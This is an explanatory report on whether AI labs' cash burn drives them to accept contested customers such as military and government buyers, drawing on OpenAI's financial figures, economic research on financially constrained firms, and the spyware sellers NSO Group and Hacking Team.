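# How cash burn affects which risky customers and uses AI labs accept

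## What cash burn is, and which customers and uses are contested

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI build large AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sell access to them. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power. For most of their history, the labs have spent more than they earned from customers, and investors have covered the difference.

A company that depends on investors' money has to keep them willing to invest, which may make it less selective about its customers. In recent years, AI labs have taken on military work, accepted money from Gulf states and loosened some of their rules on how people may use their products. Financial losses may have contributed to these changes, or the two may only have happened at the same time. There are other possible reasons for the changes, since governments pressure suppliers, rivals take the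 business a lab turns down, and some executives believe in the work. Judging the role of losses requires knowing how short of money a lab is, which is hard to tell from the news because reporters use several different figures.

### Burn, runway and loss

Cash burn is the cash a company spends in a period beyond what it takes in. Runway is how long its cash will last at the current burn, so a company with $10 billion in the bank that burns $5 billion a year has a runway of two years. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue. It can differ from cash burn because it includes costs that use no cash, such as paying staff in shares. A net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes its investors.

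OpenAI's results for 2025 show how much these can differ. The journalist Zitron published figures from the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI also booked a non-cash loss of $41.55 billion because certain investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares had become more valuable. With interest and some smaller items, the net loss came to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of this to other holders of stakes in the group, leaving the $38.53 billion reported in headlines.

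The cash burn for the same year was about $8 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Most of the gap between that and the operating loss comes from pay in shares and from computing that OpenAI covered with credits from Microsoft, its early backer and main supplier. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, which doesn't reduce its cash until it pays.

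Burn and runway are the right measures of whether a lab needs a particular customer's money. Using the $38.5 billion figure instead of the $8 billion burn overstates OpenAI's need almost fivefold, though the $8 billion probably understates it a little because credits run out.

OpenAI's runway also depends on which figures are used. Zitron found just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it cash, while The Decoder gave roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents. At the 2025 burn rate, the cash would last three years by Zitron's figure and five by The Decoder's. At the $25 billion OpenAI then expected to burn in 2026, it would last one year by Zitron's figure and about nineteen months by The Decoder's.

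### OpenAI's forecasts and its latest results

OpenAI has revised its expected cash burn several times, mostly upwards. The first three columns below come from The Decoder's table of forecasts, and the last comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published at the start of December. Figures are in billions of dollars, and a plus sign means OpenAI expected to take in more cash than it spent that year.

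| Year | Forecast, early 2025 | Forecast, third quarter 2025 | Forecast, early 2026 | Forecast, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 9 | 8 | – |
| 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
| 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| 2028 | 11 | 47 | 85 | – |
| 2029 | +12 | 8 | 51 | – |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | – |

The surplus expected for 2030 barely changes between forecasts, but the cash burn expected before then grows much larger. OpenAI also revised its forecast between the dates of the last two columns. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that in May OpenAI expected to burn about $305 billion in total from 2026 to 2030, and that by July it had lowered the figure to $278 billion. The early 2026 forecast adds up to $179 billion over the same five years.

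The December figure of $45 billion for OpenAI's 2026 cash burn may be less bad than it looks. It is 80% above the earlier $25 billion forecast, but OpenAI now expects to burn less in 2027, so the total for the two years has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion. On paper, most of the 2026 increase is spending moved forward from 2027. I would not rely on this much, because the 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

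Dina reported that the 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion, so it deserves caution.

Recent results make that tripling look hard. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion excluding pay in shares and about $13.5 billion including it. Growth has since stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put run-rate revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure. Companies choose which period to multiply, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates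 the figure.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, which the report leaves unclear, it would last almost three years at the 2026 burn rate, but not until 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 and the $130 billion in hand from the July forecast of $278 billion leaves a shortfall of about $103 billion.

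Raising that money has become harder. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion, which it has struggled to reach. Dina adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Economists call it a financial constraint when a company has difficulty raising money at a reasonable price for spending it wants to make. OpenAI's constraint is mild so far, since the reduced round still values the company at $1.25 trillion.

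### Why computing contracts demand growth

Most of OpenAI's future cash burn comes from computing it has already agreed to buy. A data centre takes years to build, and the company building it wants a committed customer before it borrows the money. So a lab commits to buying capacity long before it knows what its customers will pay, and under some contracts it must pay for that capacity even if it goes unused.

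By November 2025 OpenAI had taken on $1.4 trillion of such commitments, spread over eight years, according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reported a later estimate by an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, which puts the main contracts at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Yearly payments peak at $184 billion in 2031, more than five times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. In the July forecast that Stan described, revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year for four years.

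PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's valuation, then $852 billion, rested on the single assumption that the company would stop burning cash before these obligations peaked. OpenAI would still have to pay them if its growth slowed.

These commitments are somewhat flexible. Bernstein's analyst noted that payments start only as capacity comes into use, and that delays and cancellations could shrink them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also said in late 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the spending, arguing that having too little computing power was a bigger risk than having too much. By their account, the burn is a choice. But a lab that chooses to burn cash still depends on investors, and each long contract makes the choice harder to reverse.

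### What a $200 million contract is worth

Even a large government contract is small compared with these sums. A burn of $25 billion a year is about $68 million a day. A two-year contract with a ceiling of $200 million, the size of the awards the US Defense Department made to several labs in 2025, would cover about three days at that rate, or a day and a half at the newer figure of $45 billion a year.

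Both results overstate how much cash burn the contract would cover, because serving the customer costs money and the customer may spend far less than the contract's ceiling, which is the most it can pay. The Decoder put OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 33% in 2025. At that margin, the full $200 million would leave $66 million, enough to cover about one day of cash burn.

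The comparison depends on the date. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reported a burn of $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025, or about $14 million a day. At that rate, $200 million covered about two weeks of burn when the awards came. That is more than three days, but still too little for a company to change its principles for the money alone.

Direct revenue alone cannot explain why a lab would want such a contract, so the lab must expect something more. The most obvious possibility is later orders, because a supplier that has passed the security checks and learned how a ministry buys things has a head start on the next, larger contract. The prospect of those orders may also raise the lab's valuation. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its run-rate revenue, so an extra $100 million a year would add $2.5 billion if investors valued it at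 the same multiple. A government that relies on a lab may also treat it more favourably when deciding on power connections for data centres, export licences or regulation. People can easily cite that goodwill as a reason for a contract, but the claim is hard to check because nobody can put a figure on it.

Need for cash is a far more plausible motive for changing consumer rules than for accepting a defence contract, because consumer rules can affect much more revenue. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, according to The Decoder. If a change in what the product allows brought in an extra $5 a year from each of them, OpenAI would gain about $4.5 billion a year, enough to cover five weeks of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

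### Usage policies and contested uses

A usage policy is a lab's published set of rules for what customers may do with its models. These policies commonly forbid fraud, weapons development and covert tracking of individuals. Labs enforce them by training models to refuse prohibited requests, scanning for violations and closing accounts. A lab writes its own policy and can change it at any time. It can also agree to different terms with an important customer that asks for them.

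The any-lawful-use clause is the broadest of these special terms. It lets a government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the lab's usage policy forbids it. Supporters argue that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how a state uses its tools. But the government's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, and many of the relevant laws predate the technology. US agencies, for example, have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, on the view that this is legal. Civil liberties groups dispute that view, and the dispute matters more when a model can sift millions of such records.

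A customer or use is contested if its legality is disputed, or if it is legal but a substantial part of the public, staff or experts objects to it. The usual signs are petitions, resignations, lawsuits and opinion polls. Calling something contested does not settle who is right. Objections can also depend on how a customer uses the product. Many people object to an army using a chatbot to choose targets, but few mind it using the same chatbot to summarise its travel rules.

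### Five explanations and the evidence for each

If a lab accepts a contested customer, or drops a rule that prevented it from doing so, because it needs cash, the timing should follow its bank balance. The lab would refuse while it had fresh funding and accept once a funding round stalled or its cash was running low. It would prefer customers who pay early, and the sums would be large enough to be noticeable relative to its cash burn. Labs with rich parent companies would refuse more often.

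Deals would cluster around funding rounds and stock market listings whether a company needed cash or wanted to show investors growth. The terms of the deals help distinguish the two motives. A company short of cash takes $50 million today over a contract worth up to $200 million, whereas a company courting investors may well prefer the larger contract because it makes a better announcement. Investor presentations are also good evidence of motive, as is what a company highlights when growth disappoints. When asked about its stalled revenue, OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly".

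If government pressure explains why labs make concessions, those concessions should follow a threat or an inducement, and rich and poor labs should give way alike. Labs should also concede only what the government demands and keep their rules for everyone else. The US government has strong ways to apply pressure, including the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that bars or discourages use of a supplier in defence work.

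If competition is the reason labs accept a customer or use, the order of events is the most important evidence. One lab signs a deal, others match its terms within weeks or months, and their executives cite the rival to explain the decision. Companies with ample cash should behave the same way, even without threats from officials.

Conviction is the hardest to establish, because executives can find a principle to justify almost any sale. A change of position that coincides with a contract is weak evidence of it. Statements made before any money was involved are better evidence. Giving up money is stronger evidence still, such as by doing the work at a loss or turning down a lucrative customer on the same principle.

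These motives can also work together. A lab with three years of runway can withstand a government's threat or let a rival take a contract, but a lab with three months probably cannot. A shortage of cash could therefore matter a great deal even when the contract itself would cover almost none of the lab's costs. Comparing labs that received the same offer at about the same time, but had very different amounts of cash, could reveal this effect.

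## What finance research says about firms short of money

Economists have used records from airlines, supermarkets, factories and mines to study for decades how money trouble changes what companies do. None of the studies below covers which customers a company accepts. Most test whether companies short of money cut corners on safety and quality. Cutting corners resembles accepting a contested customer in that the company gets cash now and risks a loss later, and part of the loss may fall on other people. Two theories explain why a shortage of money would make that trade more tempting.

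### Risk shifting

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why nobody builds a large company almost entirely on borrowed money. They answered that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000, because the owner would have a strong reason to gamble. The owner would collect most of the winnings, and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

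Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million and has to choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project returns a certain $110 million, so the lenders get $100 million and the owners keep $10 million. The risky project returns either $220 million or nothing, with equal odds, so its average return is also $110 million. But the owners now get $120 million half the time, or $60 million on average, and the lenders average only $50 million. Choosing the risky project therefore shifts an average of $50 million from the lenders to the owners.

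The owners would even choose a project that destroys value. If the gamble paid $180 million or nothing with equal odds, it would return $90 million on average, $20 million less than the safe project. But the owners would expect to receive $40 million from it, four times what the safe project gives them.

Jensen and Meckling's own version is more general. They compared two projects with the same expected payoff and market value, differing only in how widely the results can vary. The owners' stake works like an option to buy the company by paying off its debt, and an option is worth more when the outcome is less certain. To gain from this, the owners have to promise the safer project, borrow the money and then switch. Lenders who expect this will monitor the company, restrict what it can do or charge more, so risk shifting is most likely where the people bearing the risk cannot do any of those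 things.

AI labs only partly fit this model. They have raised much of their money by selling shares, and shareholders lose along with the founders when a gamble fails. But some of what labs owe works like debt. If OpenAI failed, Oracle and the other suppliers that built data centres for it would lose payments they were counting on.

Startup shares can have a similar effect. Investors in startups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to a set amount from a sale before the founders receive anything. An investor who put in $1 billion and is entitled to twice that takes the first $2 billion. The founders then get nothing whether the company sells for $500 million or $2 billion, so they have little to lose from a gamble once its value has fallen that low. Such generous terms are rare, though. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Venture Fraud* that only 2.7% of US startups'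 funding rounds, weighted by size, entitled investors to more than they had put in.

With contested customers, the more important kind of risk shifting puts the risk on bystanders, who can't charge for it as lenders can. If police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face-matching product, the seller may lose a contract, but the person arrested loses far more.

### Running down a good reputation

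*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) examines how a company's debt affects its incentive to protect its reputation. When customers can't judge a product before they buy it, a company can lower the quality, charge the same price and keep the savings until customers notice. It will maintain quality as long as its reputation is worth more in future profits than it would save by cheating.

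Debt can make cutting quality profitable. Suppose cutting quality would save a company $10 million this year and cost it $30 million in later profits. Owners who are sure to receive those profits won't cut quality. But if debt leaves the company with only a one-in-four chance of surviving to earn them, the expected loss falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the savings. Customers who understand this will trust an indebted company less, which lowers its value even before it has cut quality.

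Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt can make a company's promises more believable if its assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. The likely reason is that an owner without debts could cheat customers, close the business and keep the money from selling its buildings and machines. Doing so is less attractive if lenders have first claim on that money. This exception probably doesn't much help a lab that rents most of its computing and so has few machines to sell.

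A lab's usage policy is the kind of promise this theory describes, since outsiders can rarely check how strictly the lab enforces it. The theory predicts that a company running down its reputation will accept a modest amount of money if it comes soon, whereas risk shifting predicts that a company will pursue a large gain even if it is unlikely. A contested contract can offer both a small payment now and a chance of a much larger gain.

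### A worked decision rule

A simple rule shows how these incentives might work together in a company that depends on investors. The company accepts a contract when

c + Δp·V > q·L

Here c is the profit from the contract, Δp is how much the contract raises the chance of closing the next funding round, and V is the company's value if the round closes. q is the chance of a scandal, and L is what a scandal would cost the company.

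Suppose a company is offered a $200 million contract that would earn it $20 million, a 10% profit margin. The contract also carries a 10% chance of a scandal costing $5 billion, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If the contract has no effect on fundraising, the company refuses it because the expected loss exceeds the profit. But suppose the contract raises the chance of closing its funding round by one percentage point, and the company will be worth $100 billion if the round closes. The contract then adds another $1 billion in expected value, so the company accepts.

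In the first case, profit is less than 2% of the gain. The decision depends almost entirely on the effect on fundraising, and it changes when that effect is just under half a percentage point.

| Case | Gain, $ million | Expected loss, $ million | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding chance up 1 point | 1,020 | 500 | Accept |
| No effect on funding | 20 | 500 | Refuse |
| Funding chance up 0.1 points | 120 | 500 | Refuse |
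| Up 1 point, but a 25% chance of scandal | 1,020 | 1,250 | Refuse |
| Up 1 point, but worth $95 billion without the round | 70 | 500 | Refuse |

Using the full value V in the rule assumes that the company is worth nothing if the round fails, and the last row corrects this. The assumption may be close to true for a lab with three months of runway, but a lab with years of cash or a rich parent company would keep most of its value. The rule should therefore count only the difference between the company's value with the new money and its value without it. If the company would be worth $95 billion without the money, raising the chance of closing the round by one percentage point is worth $50 million, so the company refuses the contract, while a lab about to run out of money would accept it.

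The rule also assumes that the company will still exist when the scandal breaks. If the profit arrives early enough for owners or executives to benefit whatever happens later, the scandal matters to them only if the company survives until then. If the contract didn't affect fundraising, the outlook would have to be extremely poor to change their decision, with the chance of survival below 4%. If the contract also raised the chance of closing the round by 0.1 percentage points, they would accept it at any chance of survival below 24%.

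The rule leaves out harm to other people, and harm that never becomes public costs the company nothing, however serious it is. If the events behind the scandal would also do $6 billion of harm to outsiders, the full expected cost is $1.1 billion, and someone who counted all of it would turn down the contract that the company accepts.

Some factors are hard to put into the formula. Staff may resign without a public scandal, executives may care about the work itself, and a rival may take whatever the company refuses. Δp can also be negative if investors dislike the customer. The biggest practical problem is that nobody can measure a one-point change in the odds of a funding round, so both an executive who wants a contract and an outsider who suspects a financial motive can simply assume one.

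### Airlines

The best-documented test of these ideas is Rose's (1990) *Profitability and Product Quality*, which followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each airline's operating profit margin with its accidents in the following year. Rose controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, operations in Alaska and industry-wide changes. Using the previous year's profit made it less likely that accidents were causing the low profits.

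Less profitable airlines had more accidents. An increase in profit margin of 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At early-1980s accident rates, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise and fell just short of statistical significance.

Bad management might make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe, so the link between low profits and accidents might not be causal. But when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the link became stronger and more precise. Airlines had more accidents after their less profitable years, which makes a causal effect more plausible. A financially weak airline might lack money for maintenance, care less about the long term because it may not survive, or be cutting safety while customers still trust its reputation. Rose could not separate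 these explanations with the available data.

The effect seemed largest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest airlines showed no clear effect on accidents. However, accidents are so rare that Rose could not be sure the groups really differed. The difference was clearer for less serious incidents. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of profit went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Rose suggested that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents, so the incident figures deserve less trust than the accident figures.

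A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, complicates the picture. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, where a small saving could determine whether it met the goal. If that result carries over, a company trying to reach a growth figure before a funding round may be more tempted to cut corners than one in deep trouble.

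Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, measured airlines' service by lost baggage and flight delays. Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but it was better in bankruptcy than in distress. US bankruptcy law lets an airline suspend many debt payments while it keeps flying, so it has both the money and a reason to win back passengers. Pressure to make payments soon may therefore do more damage than weak finances themselves. An AI lab can delay that pressure by raising money, and sometimes by renegotiating with its suppliers.

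### Shops, factories and mines

Supermarkets show how a company can damage itself slowly without customers complaining much. Stores that took on heavy debt ran out of items 8% to 9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*, a summary from Matsa's university of his paper *Running on Empty?* (2011). Matsa used the records of government surveyors who visit shops each month to collect prices for the US consumer price index, which also show when an item is missing from the shelf.

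Safeway, a large supermarket chain, borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. That saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimated that it cost the chain about $68 million in long-run profits as customers went elsewhere. If $68 million is the total loss, four years of savings would cover it, so the cut looks less foolish than the two figures first suggest. The example still fits the reputation theory well, because Safeway could easily count the savings but not the lost customers.

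Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) studied 6,229 French exporters and found that those with more debt sold lower-quality goods abroad, but only if they couldn't cover their current expenses from their own resources. A company burning cash meets that condition, so this result is more relevant to AI labs than most research on debt. It also suggests that a profitable company can borrow heavily without any loss of quality.

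Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether money was the cause, they used two outside events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. A company's own carelessness could not have caused those events, so a rise in recalls afterwards is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor companies. Recalls are still an imperfect measure of product failures, because companies have some choice over when to issue them.

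Workers also suffer when firms are short of money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow, and fell after unexpected gains. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), compared each workplace with itself over time and found stronger responses to cash shocks in more indebted companies. Injuries also substantially reduced company value. Spending on safety would apparently have been a good investment, so these companies may have skipped it because they could not raise the money.

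Sometimes the pressure comes directly from funders. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined companies that had broken the conditions of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. Workplace injuries and illnesses increased afterwards, and the paper attributes the increase to lenders pushing for lower costs. Investors in an AI lab have different powers and usually want growth more than savings, but the finding shows that funders can make a company less safe without asking it to reduce safety.

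The strongest evidence that a shortage of money doesn't fully explain poor safety comes from mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines as world prices moved up and down. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose, even though mines were earning more, because each hour spent on safety then meant more lost income. Extra cash that came without an increase in the value of production reduced injuries, so a lack of money mattered too, but the effect of high prices was larger.

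AI labs face both pressures, because they are burning cash while demand for their products grows quickly. A lab that takes a contested customer in a boom may do so because the business is so lucrative. But the comparison is limited, because a lab without enough computing power for all its customers loses little by refusing one. It can sell the same capacity to another waiting customer.

Pollution is most like the harm from contested customers, because the people it hurts usually don't buy from the polluter or work for it. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that US companies short of money released more toxic chemicals from their plants. The companies weighed the cost of preventing pollution against possible legal penalties, and the effect was stronger where enforcement and outside monitoring were weaker. By the same logic, an AI lab's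 shortage of cash should do the most harm where the law is unclear and outsiders can't see what the customer does.

### Misconduct in startups

The companies discussed so far were established businesses, most with ordinary debts. Startups financed by venture capital (money invested in young companies in return for shares) work differently. *Adventure Capital* (2024) notes that venture capital backs less than 1% of new US companies but nearly half of those that go on to list on the stock market. Venture capital investors expect most of their investments to disappoint and the gains from a few to make up for the rest.

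Investors and founders can want different amounts of risk. An investor with stakes in fifty companies might prefer a 5% chance of building a $10 billion business to a certain $200 million, because the gamble is worth $500 million on average. A founder whose whole fortune is in that company might choose the $200 million. Broughman and Wansley (2024), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that this conflict helps explain why investors have given founders more shares, more control and promises not to replace them. Generous terms encourage founders to take chances they would otherwise avoid. Broughman and Wansley connect the move to such terms with startups that defy regulators, grow in unsustainable ways and lose billions of dollars.

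On this view, heavy losses and rule-breaking both come from investors' demand for extreme growth, which costs a lot of money and sometimes requires ignoring the rules. A company could then burn cash and accept contested customers without the cash burn being the reason it accepts them. Aran and Geslevich Packin (2026) ask in *Due Diligence Dilemma* whether policy could make venture investors consider harm to people outside the deal, or whether growth makes such harm unavoidable. Investors have little financial reason to consider this harm unless it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

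Dyck and colleagues assembled the largest body of evidence on startup misconduct, collecting 614 cases of alleged fraud at US startups founded since 2000 from court records, government enforcement actions and news reports. Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had faced such a case. The share of startups committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over the same period, fraud fell among companies owned by private equity funds and fell or stayed flat among public companies.

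Researchers can only count fraud that somebody discovers, so Dyck and colleagues compared companies that had just listed on the stock market, because these all face similar scrutiny. Of those with venture backing, 8.6% faced a securities class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many investors) over conduct within two years of listing, compared with 3.4% of the others. After accounting for industry, size and growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points.

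Who controlled the board mattered more than the founder's background. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control, and the pattern held when the researchers compared the same company at different times. Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% higher likelihood of fraud relative to the average, perhaps because investors with small stakes leave the monitoring to one another. Founders accused of fraud went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused.

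Startups were also more likely to commit fraud later if they raised their first round when investors were paying high prices in their industry. A typical increase in those prices was associated with an increase in the likelihood of fraud equal to 27% of the average rate. A shortage of cash could still play a part, because across the whole market fraud followed high valuations by two to three years. A company that raised money on generous terms in a boom may have to justify its valuation after investors have become more cautious, and the fraud could begin when its money runs short. The study does not test this directly.

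Fraud is also a different kind of misconduct from selling to a contested customer. Investors were among the victims in 89% of the cases brought by the US securities regulator, while the general public was a victim in 6.5%. Dyck and colleagues left out cases that involved only bribery, labour violations or similar offences. Their results are good evidence that weak oversight lets founders mislead investors, but much weaker evidence about whether founders will harm strangers to please investors.

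### Whether military work attracts investors

The worked rule depends almost entirely on whether a contract makes fundraising easier. The best evidence on this for military work comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021), which compares small companies that narrowly won US Air Force research awards with those that narrowly missed out. The two groups were otherwise similar, so later differences are likely to come from the award.

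In competitions where the Air Force let companies propose their own ideas, winning made them more likely to raise venture capital and get further military contracts. Where it specified in advance what it wanted, winning had no measurable effect on either. An award seems to help when investors learn from it that a product built for ordinary customers also has a military market. This supports the idea that a government contract can be worth more than it pays. The effect is probably much smaller for a lab that investors already know well, because they learn little from one more customer.

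Traditional defence contracts are often inflexible and slow to be awarded, so a company about to run out of money would usually do better to look elsewhere. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. They preferred flexible contracts that were awarded promptly, but generally saw the US Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. That appeal fits better with hopes of a large future market, or with belief in the work, than with an urgent need for cash.

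Investors have not always welcomed military business, so a military customer could make a company harder to fund. Investors repeatedly rejected Shield AI, a US company founded in 2015 that makes drones and the software to fly them, when it first looked for funding. Many then thought the Pentagon bought too slowly for a startup to survive, and some had promised the pension funds and universities whose money they managed that they would not invest in weapons.

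By 2025 investors were competing to fund defense technology companies. Shield AI raised $240 million that March at a valuation of $5.3 billion. In June Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had shown how much cheap drones and commercial software could matter in a war, and rivalry with China had made military technology a political priority in Washington.

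In the rule, Δp went from negative to positive within about ten years. A lab with the same shortage of cash and the same principles might therefore refuse a defence contract in 2016 and accept one in 2025. The labs' need for money grew in the same years that investors, officials and much of the public became more favourable to military work, so a change of policy in 2024 or 2025 fits several explanations equally well.

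### From safety to the choice of customers

Together, these studies make it likely that a shortage of money leads some companies to cut corners. The finding holds in several industries and for several kinds of harm, and the better studies rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. But the measured effects are mostly modest: empty shelves became 8% to 9% more common, and airline accidents changed by about 7%. These figures are averages over thousands of small decisions, so they can't establish whether a shortage of cash determined a single large decision, such as whether to sign with the Pentagon.

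A contested contract is also harder to hide than poor maintenance. An airline that delays repairs hopes nobody will notice, but a lab often announces a government contract to get investors' attention. The reputation theory therefore fits public contracts poorly, though it works better for classified work or customers the seller keeps secret.

The size of the leading AI labs is another reason to doubt that these findings apply to them. The largest airlines in Rose's study showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could raise money easily and regulators watched them closely. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise far more money than any airline in that study could, and they face constant attention from the press. But OpenAI still can't cover its expenses from its own income, and debt lowered quality among the French exporters when they couldn't either. The effect is more likely to appear at a smaller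 AI company with the same losses and less public attention.

The evidence applies most directly to the rules labs set for ordinary users. A lab can relax its filters a little, review fewer accounts or permit a new kind of content, and each change may bring in revenue immediately while the harm builds slowly. Like Safeway's managers, the lab's executives can measure the added revenue within months but may need years to learn how much harm the change did.

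## Spyware sellers under financial pressure: NSO Group and Hacking Team

NSO Group of Israel and Hacking Team of Italy sold governments software for breaking into phones and computers. Both ran short of money while critics were attacking them for selling to repressive states. Lawsuits at NSO and a leak at Hacking Team later exposed what managers, owners and lenders had written about those customers. The two firms are a closer comparison for AI labs than airlines or supermarkets because their managers were deciding whom to sell to.

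NSO's main product, Pegasus, can take over an iPhone or Android phone without its owner tapping anything, as 9to5Mac's *iPhone spyware maker NSO struggled to make payroll* (2022) explains. The customer can then copy the phone's data and switch on its camera and microphone. Hacking Team's Remote Control System did much the same on phones and computers. Police can use these tools against kidnappers and terrorists, but the tools work equally well for spying on journalists.

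Both firms said they could not see whom their customers were watching, so their main safeguard was choosing customers carefully before a sale. A 2007 Israeli law regulates exports of cyber technology, and the country's defence ministry weighs national security and strategy when deciding on exports, according to a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2021). NSO also vetted customers and labelled some "elevated risk". Its contracts required governments to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism, and NSO said it could suspend those that broke the terms. Hacking Team paid a law firm to review twice a year which countries it could legally sell to.

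In December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, disputed the claim that the seller cannot see the surveillance, alleging that NSO had access to Pegasus data (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO rejects the allegation. If Tusk is right, the company could have checked how customers used Pegasus long after the sale.

### How NSO's owners came to owe $500 million

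In 2019 NSO's founders, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, and Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, bought out the American fund that owned 70% of the company. The deal valued NSO at more than $1 billion. Globes' *Squabbling threatens NSO sale* describes the funding as $290 million from Novalpina, $100 million in shares from Hulio's group and $400 million in loans. The credit rating agency Moody's listed loans of $300 million and €177 million, both due in March 2025, totaling about $500 million, the figure most later accounts use.

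The loans paid for the buyout, so they gave NSO little or no new money. A holding company above NSO owed the debt, but it probably had to rely on NSO's earnings to repay it. Globes estimated the yearly interest at $65 million.

NSO could support that debt only while it kept selling. The figures below come from Bloomberg News' *NSO Group Burned Up Most of Its Cash* (2021), which cites private financial documents and an unnamed source.

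| Period | Revenue, $ million | Cash at end of period, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 250 | – |
| 2019 | just over 290 | 50 |
| 2020 | just over 225 | 44 |
| January–September 2021 | 176 | 16 |

NSO's operating income for those nine months of 2021 was $45 million, or about $60 million a year, already less than the estimated interest. NSO was also spending heavily on drone defence and data analysis, which it hoped would attract a buyer. It had drawn its entire $30 million bank credit line, and it made a $15 million payment to shareholders that also helped finance new investments.

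In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation into the use of Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and activists. In November the US Commerce Department put NSO on an export blacklist. American companies now needed a licence to supply NSO, and officials would deny applications by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

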